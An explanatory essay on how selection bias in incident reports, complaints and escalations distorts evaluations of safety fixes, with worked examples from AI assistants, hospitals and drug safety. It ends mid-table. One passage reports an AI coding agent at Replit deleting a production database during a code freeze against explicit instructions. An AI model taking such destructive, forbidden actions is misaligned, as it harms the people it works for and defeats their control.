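# Selection bias in incident reports and escalations used to evaluate safety interventions

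## What reported cases can and cannot show about a safety fix

A safety intervention is a change meant to prevent or reduce harm, such as a drug, a content filter, a monitor that watches an AI system or a retrained model. People often judge whether such a fix works from the cases that reached a reviewer, such as incident reports, complaints, lawsuits and problems that a junior colleague could not settle. Those cases are rarely a fair sample of what happened. A chatbot conversation that ends in an injury may bring a complaint or a lawsuit, while one that ends well is usually recorded only in the server logs. An evaluator who sees mostly the injuries can mistake a good fix for a useless one or, under other conditions, a useless fix for a good one. This kind of error is called selection bias. Medicine and aviation have dealt with it for decades, and people who evaluate safeguards on AI systems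 now face it too.

### Who reports, and why evaluators use the reports

An incident report records an event that caused harm or a near miss, which could have caused harm but did not. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both as incidents. Who writes the report depends on the channel. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes between mandatory reporting, which regulations impose on organisations, voluntary reporting by individuals and groups, and citizen reporting by the public, journalists and watchdogs. A well-known voluntary channel is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), in which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others describe incidents they took part in or saw. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, offers them limited immunity from enforcement if they file within ten days.

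Legal duties to report AI incidents are still narrow. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that California's law on frontier models, and New York's from 2027, bind only a handful of developers and cover only catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control. The public databases therefore depend on press coverage and volunteers. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) stresses that developers can see far more of what their own systems do than outsiders can.

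An escalation is a case that someone passes to a person with more expertise or authority because they could not settle it themselves. For example, a nurse calls the senior doctor, or a support worker at an AI company forwards a conversation to the safety team. Escalations mostly stay inside the organisation, and easy cases are never escalated. Reported cases consist of incident reports and escalations.

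Reported cases appeal to evaluators because they already exist and concern real use rather than a laboratory test. Wei and Heim list evaluating safety mitigations among the uses of incident information. Government regulators in England have used incident reports to assess the safety of whole hospitals. *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) examines this practice. Evaluators also use complaints. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, who found that laws requiring companies to report cybersecurity incidents to state attorneys general cut consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Because the study counted complaints, the figure measures the change in theft only if victims were as likely to complain after the laws as before.

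### Risk, exposure and the two ratios

A hypothetical AI assistant has 1,000 conversations a month that could end in harm to the user or someone else. A safeguard reduces the number that do from 400 to 100.

The 1,000 conversations are the exposure, or denominator, which is the number of occasions on which the harm could have happened, whether or not anybody reported it. The same harms give a different rate depending on the unit counted. For AI in hospitals, *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) considers three candidates: every output a model generates, every decision in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and every patient encounter during which an AI system is active. Self-driving cars are an easier case because regulators can count the miles.

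Risk is the share of the exposure that ends in harm:

risk = cases that end in harm ÷ exposure

For the assistant it is 400 ÷ 1,000, or 40%, without the safeguard and 100 ÷ 1,000, or 10%, with it. The risk ratio compares the two:

risk ratio = risk with the fix ÷ risk without it

Here the ratio is 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25. The safeguard leaves a quarter of the harm, so the true reduction is 75%.

Odds are the ratio of harmful cases to harmless ones, while risk is the share of all cases that are harmful. The odds of harm are 400 to 600 (0.67) without the safeguard and 100 to 900 (0.11) with it.

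odds ratio = odds with the fix ÷ odds without it

This comes to one sixth, or about 0.17. An evaluator who mistook it for a risk ratio would conclude that the safeguard reduced risk by 83%. The two ratios are nearly equal when harm is rare, but not at a risk of 40%.

### What the reviewers see

Now suppose people report half of the harmful conversations and 1% of the others. These are reporting probabilities, the chance that a case of a given kind is reported.

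| In one month | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations (exposure) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| End in harm | 400 | 100 |
| End without harm | 600 | 900 |
| **True risk of harm** | **40%** | **10%** |
| Reports of harmful conversations (half) | 200 | 50 |
| Reports of harmless conversations (1%) | 6 | 9 |
| All reported cases | 206 | 59 |
| **Share of reported cases that ended in harm** | **97%** | **85%** |

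The safeguard cut harm by 75%, and harm now follows in 10% of dangerous conversations, but the reported cases make it look much less effective. With the safeguard on, reviewers get 59 cases, 50 of which ended in harm, so they may well conclude that it fails 85% of the time. Comparing these cases with those from the earlier month is also misleading. The harmful share was 97% then, so the safeguard seems to have cut harm by only about 13%.

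The reviewers' arithmetic is correct. They have worked out how many *reported* conversations ended in harm, and the question was how many *dangerous* ones did. A formula connects the two figures. If *h* is the reporting probability for harmful cases and *n* the one for harmless cases, then

harmful share of reports = (risk × *h*) ÷ (risk × *h* + (1 − risk) × *n*)

When *h* and *n* are equal they cancel, and the share among the reports equals the true risk. In the example *h* is fifty times *n*, and the reports look grim however well the safeguard works. Even if it cut the risk to 1%, a third of the reported cases would still have ended in harm. (The odds ratio, as it happens, comes out at one sixth in the reports too, because here the fifty cancels.)

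Selection bias is an error in an estimate that arises because a case's chance of entering the data depends on the intervention, the outcome or both. In the table, that chance depends only on the outcome, which is enough to change the figure from 10% to 85%.

Hospital evidence suggests that the invented reporting probabilities are plausible. *Incident reporting systems*, a comparison of two hospital divisions, cites research in which the reporting system held only 15% of the incidents found by reviewing patients' charts, so a reporting probability of one half is generous. Reporting systems also miss harmless incidents. *Retrospective record review in proactive patient safety work* describes no-harm incidents in as many as a quarter of orthopaedic admissions, considerably more than were recorded in five reporting systems.

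Harmful events can be overrepresented in incident reports even when most reports describe no harm. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents had caused no harm, and an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harm events. If both figures held in the same hospital, a harmful event would be up to about 65 times as likely as a near miss to be reported. This is a rough calculation from two unrelated sources, and it shows only that a ratio of fifty is not absurd.

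Collections of AI incidents show the pattern too. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) assembled 487 public records about AI agents, systems that act through tools such as a browser or a command line. Real harm had occurred in 184 of them (38%), but that figure depends heavily on how each event became public. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker, but in only 5 of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations and researchers' vulnerability disclosures. More reports from researchers would lower the 38% without making any agent safer, so Kumar and colleagues do not treat it as a measure of risk.

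They also decline to judge safeguards from the registry. For 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not show how any control performed, and controls that work seldom appear in public reports. The team's employer sells agent-security products, which is a reason for some care about how the team chose and labelled cases. It is little reason to doubt their refusal to judge safeguards, since a vendor gains little from that refusal.

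### Learning from a case and measuring a rate

A single report can still be enough to disprove a claim that a safeguard always works. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live production database during a code freeze, after repeated instructions not to change anything. If the account is accurate, such instructions do not always hold an agent back. The agent also issued several consequential commands without a human approving each one, which helps explain the failure and gives engineers something they can act on quickly.

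A collection of cases can also show what a test leaves out. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The registry includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, 87 of which did real harm. A safeguard could pass the whole benchmark without being tested on failures of this kind, such as the one at Replit.

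Unlike any of this, a failure rate needs a denominator, and the Replit report cannot supply one because nobody knows how many code freezes other agents respected. Adding more reports of the same sort does not help. Older reporting systems have the same limitation. The FAA advises against using ASRS reports to determine distributions or trends, but recommends them for finding hazards and the precursors of accidents. According to the FDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, the US drug regulator's reports cannot be used to estimate how often a reaction occurs. The agency's newer database, AEMS, opens with a disclaimer that also rules out using these data alone to compare rates over time or between products, according to the Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA’s New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database*.

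Confirmed reports set a lower bound on harm. Fifty of them mean at least fifty harmful conversations, and if the evaluator knows from other records that there were 1,000 dangerous conversations, the risk is at least 5%. Mengesha and colleagues use incident databases this way. The bound depends on the reports being confirmed, though. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* carries a notice that the agency does not verify the reports, and the FDA does not require proof that the product caused the event.

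### The error can run either way

The bias in the table makes the safeguard look less effective than it is, but bias can just as easily make a safeguard look more effective. Suppose the safeguard does nothing, so 400 conversations a month still end in harm, but the company moves its complaint form to a page that few users find. The probability that a harmful conversation is reported drops from one half to one eighth. Reports of harm fall from 200 to 50, and the company can announce a 75% reduction in harm even though the amount of harm has not changed.

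Growth in use has the opposite effect, making a fix that works look worthless. If the working safeguard arrives just as dangerous conversations rise from 1,000 to 4,000 a month, 400 of them end in harm and reviewers get 200 reports, the same number as before.

Mengesha and colleagues found something close to this when they estimated how often chatbots in the United States encourage, or fail to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database rose from 2 in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Their estimate of harmful conversations rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but conversations in which users sought support on the subject rose from about 4 million to 12 million. Harm per conversation therefore fell by somewhat less than half, even though both reports and total harm increased. The estimate is fragile because it applies OpenAI's percentages to every other company's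 chatbot, and the researchers' model gave only 59% weight to the interpretation that exposure had grown while harm per conversation fell.

The direction of the bias in a given set of reports is often a matter of judgement. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a work on AI insurance, public attention to AI brings more reports into the AI Incident Database, while growing familiarity makes each incident less newsworthy. The work offers only a suspicion that underreporting heavily dominates. Hospital reports are similarly hard to interpret. *Getting the whole story* finds that reported incidents often reflect a hospital's reporting culture rather than its actual pattern of unsafe care.

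The first step, then, is to state which harm, exposure and comparison the question concerns, since a rate can't be calculated without an exposure. The evaluator then traces how a case gets from the event to the reviewer. Some reported cases will have reached the fix too late for it to help, and the evaluator has to separate these before counting failures. When comparing reports from before and after the fix, the evaluator also has to check whether reporting or use changed. A fix that passes a test on the failures that prompted it still has to be tested on others. Unreported cases have to come from another source, such as a random audit, which reviews cases drawn by chance from all activity, and the fix needs a fair comparison group. With such data the evaluator can correct the estimate or at least put bounds on it. The evaluator can also ask where the cases in a published success story came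 from.

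## Stating the question and tracing how cases come to be reported

An evaluator can state the question by describing the randomised trial that would answer it, even if nobody will run that trial. The epidemiologists Miguel Hernán and James Robins call this a target trial. Its protocol specifies the eligible cases, the options being compared, when follow-up starts and the outcome. Reported cases nearly always depart from the protocol in some way, and writing it down makes the departures easier to find.

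### The trial the evaluator would run

Suppose the safeguard on the AI assistant from the previous section scans every message and, when it finds signs of danger, interrupts with a warning and a helpline number. A trial would switch it on for half the users, chosen at random, and leave it off for the rest. A company that believes its safeguard works may reasonably refuse to withhold it, but it can still write the trial's protocol.

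| Decision | In the trial | In the reported cases |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Every conversation from the first message that meets a fixed definition of danger | Conversations that somebody complained about or passed up |
| What the evaluator compares | Safeguard on against safeguard off, with the same model in the same month | Often only cases with the safeguard on |
| When follow-up starts | At that first dangerous message | Often when the complaint arrives |
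| Which outcome counts | Harm to anyone within 30 days, whether or not anybody complains | The harm that the complaint describes |

Eligibility needs the most care, because the safeguard must not influence which conversations count. For example, an evaluator might count only conversations in which the user went on to describe a detailed plan. Suppose that without the safeguard, all 1,000 dangerous conversations reach that point and 400 end in harm, a risk of 40%. With the safeguard, a warning keeps 800 of them from reaching that point, and the other 200 include all 100 harms that still occur. The measured risk rises to 50%, so the safeguard appears to make things worse even though it prevents three quarters of the harm. Eligibility must therefore depend on something that happens before the safeguard can act.

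The trial assigns users rather than conversations because a user who sees a warning can open a new conversation. If the safeguard were off in the new one, any harm that followed would count against the wrong group.

Results can also depend on when the evaluator looks up the facts. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, a catalogue of ways medical studies go wrong, gives an example from the Framingham Study of heart disease. Men whose cholesterol was in the top quarter at their first examination had 2.4 times the odds of developing coronary heart disease by the sixth. When the investigators instead compared men with and without the disease at the sixth examination, using cholesterol measured at that time, the odds ratio fell to 1.16. Deaths did not explain the drop, since the pattern was similar among men who survived to the sixth examination. The investigators suspected that patients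 ate more carefully after they fell ill.

The same mistake is easy to make with the assistant. If the company switches the safeguard on for any user who complains, and the evaluator checks the safeguard's status on the day the complaint is filed, harms that happened without it will look like failures of the safeguard. The evaluator needs the status at the time of the first dangerous message.

Mengesha and colleagues offer a shorter template for tracking a harm over time, called SORT (subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe). For the assistant, the SORT question would be how many conversations that show signs of danger end in harm each month. The idea comes from PICO (patient, intervention, comparison, outcome), a template that doctors use to frame clinical questions. SORT has no slot for a comparison, so someone evaluating a fix has to add one.

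They also suggest checking whether the question is too narrow. For instance, a search for teenage suicides assisted by a language model would turn up few exact matches and many near ones, such as adult cases or attempts. When near matches greatly outnumber exact ones, they advise revising the question. An evaluator who does so should also revise the exposure, because adding adults to the harms but leaving them out of the denominator would inflate the estimated risk.

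### Six stages from a harm to a report

After writing the protocol, the evaluator can ask how the cases became available. Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a public incident database as a funnel with six stages. The harm has to be detectable (detection), and someone has to recognise it as an AI failure (attribution). Someone has to make a record that survives (recording). The record has to reach a person who reports it (disclosure), the database has to pick up the report (capture), and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident (scope).

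Some cases are lost at each stage of reporting, and the losses compound. The table uses invented percentages to show how many of 10,000 cases of each of two harms remain after each stage. In the sudden, public harm, the assistant gives dangerous instructions, a user is injured and a screenshot spreads online. In the slow, private harm, a user talks to the assistant every night for a year and gradually drops every friend.

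| Stage | Sudden harm: share that gets through | Cases left | Slow harm: share that gets through | Cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 95% | 9,500 | 30% | 3,000 |
| Attribution | 90% | 8,550 | 20% | 600 |
| Recording | 95% | 8,123 | 50% | 300 |
| Disclosure | 80% | 6,498 | 10% | 30 |
| Capture | 70% | 4,549 | 20% | 6 |
| Scope | 95% | 4,321 | 70% | 4 |

About 43% of the sudden harms reach the database, against 0.04% of the slow ones. That is a ratio of roughly 1,000 to 1, although at no single stage does the sudden harm have more than an eightfold advantage. (Each percentage refers to the cases that survived the stage before, so the multiplication does not assume that the stages are independent.)

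An evaluator who relied only on this database would misjudge almost any fix for the slow harm. Eliminating that harm would spare 10,000 people but lower the number of entries only from 4,325 to 4,321. Preventing a tenth of the sudden harms would spare 1,000 people and remove 432 entries.

Mengesha and colleagues' example of a harm that is likely to be reported is a US chatbot whose shocking output goes viral and draws a public statement from the company. Their example of one that is unlikely to be reported is a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single victim can afford to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern.

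The funnel was designed for public databases, but it also fits a company's complaint channel. The previous section assumed that users report half of the harmful conversations. Six stages that each let through 89% of cases would produce that rate. If each stage let through 72%, about 14% of cases would be reported. A channel can therefore lose most of its cases without any stage looking especially bad to the people who run it.

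### Referral concentrates the hard cases

Escalations pass through further filters, because someone at each level decides which cases to send up. Sackett called the result referral filter bias. As patients move from a family doctor to a local hospital and then to a specialist centre, rare causes, multiple diagnoses and "hopeless cases" may become more common among them. His example is high blood pressure at the Cleveland Clinic, a large American referral hospital, where the condition is more likely than usual to be secondary, meaning caused by another disease.

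For example, suppose the assistant's support desk receives 2,000 cases, 100 complex and 1,900 simple. Support workers pass 60% of the complex cases and 10% of the simple ones to a supervisor, who passes the same percentages of the cases received to the safety team.

| Level | Complex cases | Simple cases | Complex share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support desk | 100 | 1,900 | 5% |
| Supervisor | 60 | 190 | 24% |
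| Safety team | 36 | 19 | 65% |

Each referral multiplies the odds that a case is complex by six. Suppose the safeguard prevents harm in 95% of simple cases and 40% of complex ones. It then succeeds in 92% of all cases that reach the support desk, but only 59% of those that reach the safety team. The gap arises because staff refer the difficult cases, as they should, even though nobody selects cases by outcome. As a result, the people with the most authority over the safeguard mostly see the kind of case it handles worst. Their cases are still the right ones for learning how it fails on complex problems.

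The size of the effect in practice is less certain than the mechanism. *Referral filter bias*, an entry in the Catalog of Bias, an online reference work on research errors, notes that its editors know of no formal evaluation of the effect. An evaluator with access to all levels can measure it directly by recording the complexity of a random sample of cases at each level.

### When the fix changes who complains

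In the previous section, the odds ratio among the reports was correct even though the reports exaggerated the risk. That depended on the safeguard having no direct effect on who complained. In 1946 Joseph Berkson, an American physician and statistician, described what can happen when both variables under study affect a case's chance of entering the data.

He argued that if two diseases each bring people to hospital, researchers who study only hospital patients may find a link between the two diseases that does not exist in the population. The idea remained theoretical for some 30 years, until Sackett and his colleagues tested it with household interviews of 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. One of their comparisons was between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and organs of movement.

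| Condition | People interviewed | In hospital in the previous six months | Share in hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both diseases | 17 | 5 | 29% |
| Respiratory disease only | 207 | 15 | 7% |
| Bone or movement disease only | 184 | 18 | 10% |
| Neither | 2,376 | 219 | 9% |
| **Odds ratio between the diseases** | **1.06** | **4.06** | |

The two diseases were almost unrelated in the population. Among hospital patients, people with one had four times the odds of having the other, because people with both were about three times as likely as anyone else to have been admitted.

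The bias can also run in the opposite direction. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio was 1.89 in the population and 0.37 in hospital. This is much weaker evidence, since the hospital figure rests on a single patient who had both conditions. By a standard approximation, that figure's 95% confidence interval is about 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the population figure. The interval for the earlier odds ratio of 4.06 is about 1.3 to 12.

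Statisticians call hospital admission a collider here because it is a common effect of two variables, in this case the diseases. The diseases are unrelated in the general population but correlated among hospital patients, because both affect who is admitted.

A complaint about the assistant is also a collider if both harm and the safeguard make complaints more likely. Suppose the company runs the trial described above, with 1,000 dangerous conversations in each group, and the safeguard prevents no harm, so 400 conversations in each group end in harm. Users complain about half of the harmful conversations in both groups. They complain about 1% of the harmless ones when the safeguard is off and 5% when it is on, because unnecessary warnings annoy people.

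| | Safeguard off | Safeguard on |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that end in harm | 400 | 400 |
| Conversations that end without harm | 600 | 600 |
| Complaints about harmful conversations | 200 | 200 |
| Complaints about harmless conversations | 6 | 30 |
| **Odds of harm among all conversations** | **0.67** | **0.67** |
| **Odds of harm among complaints** | **33.3** | **6.7** |

The odds ratio among the complaints is 0.2, so a safeguard that does nothing seems to cut the odds of harm by 80%. Random assignment does not prevent this error in a trial that takes its outcomes from complaints, because users decide whether to complain after they are assigned.

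A small change in the design reverses the error. If the warning came with a link to the complaint form, users might report four fifths of the harmful conversations instead of half. With harmless complaints at 1% in both groups, the odds ratio would be 1.6 and the useless safeguard would seem to cause harm. In general, with *h* and *n* again standing for the reporting probabilities of harmful and harmless cases,

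odds ratio among reports = true odds ratio × (*h* ÷ *n* with the fix) ÷ (*h* ÷ *n* without it)

The fix can therefore raise or lower complaints overall without changing the odds ratio, provided that it changes *h* and *n* by the same factor. If it changes one by a larger factor than the other, it distorts the odds ratio, and the complaints alone are not enough to tell whether this has happened. Sackett quotes Berkson's view that there is no ready way to correct the error without collecting data that would answer the original question anyway. That is a little too pessimistic in the assistant's case, because a modest sample of unreported conversations may be enough to estimate *h* and *n*, but the correction does require information from outside the complaints.

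### Long-lasting cases fill the clinic

How long a case lasts also affects how likely it is to be seen. In 1984 the psychologists Patricia and Jacob Cohen published a short paper on what they called the clinician's illusion. According to Green (2014), in *The Clinician's Illusion*, they had noticed that clinicians tended to overestimate the severity of serious mental health problems, and suspected a systematic bias. The bias arises because patients who stay ill for years keep coming to the clinic, while those who recover in weeks soon stop.

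In a clinic with a steady flow of patients,

patients in care on a given day = new patients per month × months that each stays

Suppose 100 people a month start a treatment at a clinic. It works for 90 of them, who leave after a month, and fails for 10, who keep attending for two years. On any given day, the clinic has 90 × 1 = 90 patients who are about to recover and 10 × 24 = 240 who are not, so 73% of current patients are people the treatment does not help. A doctor who judged it by those patients would give it up, even though it works for 90% of the people who start it.

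The same thing happens wherever people review a list of open cases. If the assistant's safety team meets every Monday to go through unresolved escalations, it will discuss a case that stays open for six months about 26 times, and it may never discuss a case that someone settles on Tuesday. Reviewers can avoid this by following every case that began in a given period. Of the 100 people who began treatment at the clinic in March, 10 are failures no matter how long they keep attending.

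A fix that works faster looks even less effective in the clinic. If the 90 who recover took a week instead of a month, only about 21 of them would be in the clinic on a given day, and the share of failures there would rise from 73% to 92%.

### How much gets through in hospitals and drug safety

Invented percentages illustrate how the filters work, but not how strong they are. Measuring their strength requires finding harms by a method that does not depend on reports, then checking which were reported. The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has done this twice for hospital patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme that mainly covers older people.

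The earlier study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), began with harms the office had already identified among patients who left hospital in October 2008. The office had found that 13.5% of these patients suffered serious harm from their care, such as a longer stay, permanent disability or death, and another 13.5% suffered temporary harm that needed treatment. Investigators then asked the hospitals for any incident reports on these events. All 189 hospitals surveyed had a reporting system, and together the systems had captured an estimated 14% of the harm.

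The reasons that 86% of events went unreported correspond roughly to stages of the funnel. According to hospital administrators, staff had not considered 62% of all events reportable, which is a loss at attribution or scope. Another 25% were of a kind that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time, which is a loss at disclosure. (The two figures add up to 87% rather than 86% because of rounding.) Better forms or stronger encouragement to report would have done little to get the 62% reported. Of the 40 events that staff did report, 28 led to an investigation and 5 to a change of policy.

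A second study, the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, appeared in July 2025 and traced harms among patients discharged in October 2018. This time the hospitals had captured about half, but that figure also includes harms they found through other surveillance systems, so it does not show that reporting had more than tripled. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that hospitals most often found the 94 captured events by reviewing medical records (54%) or monitoring patients in real time (40%).

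Fierce Healthcare also reports that hospitals were no more likely to capture serious harms than temporary ones, whereas the running example assumes that severity makes a report much more likely. This is not strong evidence against that assumption, because most captures came from record reviews and monitors, which don't depend on a person deciding that a case is bad enough to report. But an evaluator should check how each case came in before assuming that a collection leans towards severe cases.

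Institutions can fail to report a serious harm even when the law requires them to report it and the harm is sudden and hard to overlook. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Adverse Events* page lists a September 2025 study in which nursing homes had failed to report 43% of residents' falls that caused major injury and hospitalization.

More cases are lost between the institution and outside bodies. According to a news item in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025), the inspector general's work found that hospitals voluntarily reported 7 of 79 harms that they were not required to report externally. If hospitals capture half of all harms and pass on about a tenth of those, an outside body that relies on voluntary reports receives about one in twenty.

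Hazell and Shakir's systematic review, published in 2006, covered studies that compared spontaneous reports of adverse drug reactions with reactions found by other means. They concluded that under-reporting was widespread, even for serious reactions. The share of reactions that a regulator misses also varies with the drug and the setting, so an evaluator cannot reliably estimate the number of reactions to a new medicine by multiplying its reports by an average factor from older ones.

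### What gets into the AI incident databases

No comparable measurement exists for AI incidents, because nobody has an independent list of harms to check the databases against. Researchers can still describe how entries get into the databases, and that indicates which harms are likely to be missing.

The two best-known general collections are the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM). When Mengesha and colleagues wrote, the AIID had 1,460 incidents. AIM had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to an incident. Volunteers send the AIID mostly news articles, which editors then check. AIM uses language models to sort clusters of articles from a news service.

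Of the 5,866 submissions to the AIID, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit an article when they come across one, according to the database's correspondence with them. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 AIID incidents and found that the most prolific submitters were current or former editors. One said they stopped searching for more articles on an incident when the coverage offered nothing new or time ran out. The number of entries therefore depends partly on how busy a small group is. Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian (2024), in *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism*, a student project on the database's blog, attribute a dip in reports in 2022 to data collection rather than to fewer incidents.

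The interests of the people who submit reports can also affect which incidents are recorded. Richards and colleagues counted seven incidents that involved police use of ShotSpotter, a system that locates gunfire from sound recordings. They caution that the concentration of police cases may reflect the small team that submitted many of them. They also describe the AIID's reports as almost exclusively English and warn that journalists prefer surprising and controversial stories. That preference would make journalists less likely to cover an AI system that fails in the same ordinary way every day.

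A database can also overcount incidents. AIM treats articles as one event only if they appear within a few days of each other, but coverage of an incident often continues for months. It also includes general articles about a type of harm. When Mengesha and colleagues searched it for cases of chatbots and self-harm in the United States in 2025, they found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. An evaluator who counts entries without reading them could mistake coverage of one long court case for many new incidents.

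The consequences are clearest in work that tries to draw policy conclusions from such data. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported incidents that involved children, 1,143 from AIM, 141 from a third repository, AIAAIC, and 47 from the AIID. They assigned each incident one main failure. In 779 cases (59%) it was in how people or organisations had deployed the system, and in 196 (15%) it was a technical failure of the model. They conclude that testing models is necessary but cannot by itself anticipate the harms most often documented for children.

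Jiao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their material. The repositories draw mostly on English-language news, legal and regulatory sources, and they did not record the country of each incident. Slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce a single event that anyone could report. Every account comes from a journalist, litigant, regulator or company rather than from a child. Sexualised depiction was the most frequent type of harm to individual children, with 316 cases, but Jiao and colleagues present this count as a fact about public reporting, not as evidence that sexualised depiction outweighs dependence.

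The same caution should apply to the 59%, where their conclusion seems to go somewhat further than the data. The category includes 227 cases of failure to comply with rules, and a regulator's action against a company almost always creates a public record, while a model's bad advice to a lonely teenager in a private conversation usually creates none. Technical failures could therefore make up much more than 15% of actual incidents without the repositories showing it. A few well-documented cases are enough to support their argument that a model can pass every benchmark and still do harm in a badly designed product. But anyone deciding which kind of fix to fund needs the proportions, which the reporting process may have distorted.

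### Where the fix alters the path

The evaluator must now check whether the fix itself changes any of the stages. Sackett calls one version of this unmasking bias. In the 1970s researchers suspected that oestrogen treatment after the menopause caused cancer of the womb lining. Horwitz and Feinstein pointed out that oestrogen can make women bleed, and that bleeding leads doctors to look for cancer. Among women in a tumour registry, the odds ratio between oestrogen and the cancer was 9.8. Among women who had all undergone the same kinds of diagnostic operation at the same institution, it was 1.7, so most of the apparent danger disappeared when doctors searched for cancer equally thoroughly in oestrogen users and non-users. Sackett was not sure that the lower figure was right either, since matching patients so closely on how doctors examined them might hide part of a real effect.

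The same error can arise in evaluating AI monitors. When a monitor flags a conversation, someone reads it and may find harm that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Better monitors uncover more harm, so harm appears more common when they are in use. An evaluator can guard against this by having staff read the same number of conversations, chosen in the same way, with the monitor on and off.

The table below traces how cases come to be reported through the assistant's complaint channel. An evaluator of another fix can keep the stages and replace the entries, ideally after talking to the people who handle the complaints. If the last column says yes, the next step is to establish whether the change affects harmful and harmless cases by the same factor. If it does, the odds ratio among the reports is still usable.

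| Stage | Who drops out here | Does the safeguard change the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Users who come to harm slowly, or after they stop using the assistant | Yes. Staff read the conversations in which a warning appeared and find harms they would otherwise miss. |
| Attribution | Users and families who blame something other than the assistant | Perhaps. After a warning, a user may feel that the assistant did its part. |
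| Recording | Users who delete their history, or whose logs expire before anyone looks | Yes, if the company keeps conversations with a warning for longer. |
| Disclosure | Users who are ashamed, too ill to write or no longer alive, and those who cannot find the form | Yes. Needless warnings bring complaints about harmless conversations, and a link to the form would bring more reports of harm. |
| Capture | People whose complaints go to the wrong team or are in a language its staff cannot read | Probably not. |
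| Scope | People whose harm does not fit the company's definition of an incident | Yes, if the company stops counting cases in which the user ignored a warning. |

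## Cases that arrive too late for the intervention to work

Most safety interventions can change an outcome only during a limited period, called the intervention window. An antidote has to reach the blood before the poison has done its damage, and a warning has to reach a user who can still change their mind. A late case is one that reaches the intervention after the window has closed or nearly closed. Late cases tend to end badly, and people report bad outcomes, so the reports may mostly describe cases that the intervention had little chance to help.

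In the running example, the safeguard reduces the number of conversations that end in harm from 400 a month to 100. Suppose it interrupts 800 of the 1,000 dangerous conversations early, and the risk of harm in those falls from 40% to 2.5%. In the other 200, it interrupts after the user has made up their mind, and the risk stays at 40%.

| | Caught early | Caught late | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous conversations | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
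| End in harm without the safeguard | 320 | 80 | 400 |
| End in harm with the safeguard | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Risk with the safeguard | 2.5% | 40% | 10% |
| Reports of harm (half) | 10 | 40 | 50 |

Late cases make up only a fifth of the dangerous cases but account for 40 of the 50 harm reports. In those 40, a reviewer will read that the warning appeared and the user came to harm anyway. If support staff mainly escalate long conversations, which is a form of referral filter bias, the safety team may see almost only late cases. The risk in those is 40% with or without the safeguard, so the team will conclude that the safeguard does nothing, which is true of the cases they see.

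When late cases get no benefit at all, and early and late cases would face the same risk without the fix, a simple formula gives the overall effect:

overall reduction in harm = share of cases reached in time × reduction among those cases

For the assistant this is 80% × 93.75% = 75%. The formula also helps decide what to improve. Making the safeguard perfect in early cases would prevent 20 more harms a month, while catching half of the late cases early, with no other improvement, would prevent about 38. A team that blamed the 40 bad reports on the warning's wording would probably work on the wording, even though showing the same warning sooner would prevent more harms.

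If evaluators label a case "too late" only because the intervention failed, their evaluation can never show that the intervention doesn't work. They have to set the time limit before looking at the outcomes, using evidence about how the intervention works or how quickly its effect fades with delay. Paracetamol poisoning is a useful example because doctors have both kinds of evidence.

### Paracetamol and its antidote

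Paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) is safe at normal doses. The body turns about 5% of a dose into a by-product that is toxic to the liver, and a substance called glutathione quickly neutralises it. An overdose can use up the glutathione, and the by-product can then injure the liver. The antidote, acetylcysteine, prevents the injury mainly by restoring the glutathione (Heard, *Acetylcysteine for Acetaminophen Poisoning*, 2008), so it has to be given while some of the injury can still be prevented.

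Smilkstein, Knapp and colleagues (1988), in *Efficacy of oral N-acetylcysteine in the treatment of acetaminophen overdose*, followed 2,540 patients who took the antidote by mouth and grouped them by the amount of paracetamol in their blood and how long they had waited for treatment.

| Antidote started after the overdose | Patients | Share who developed liver damage |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 hours | At probable risk | 6.1% |
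| 10 to 24 hours | At probable risk | 26.4% |
| 16 to 24 hours | At high risk | 41% |

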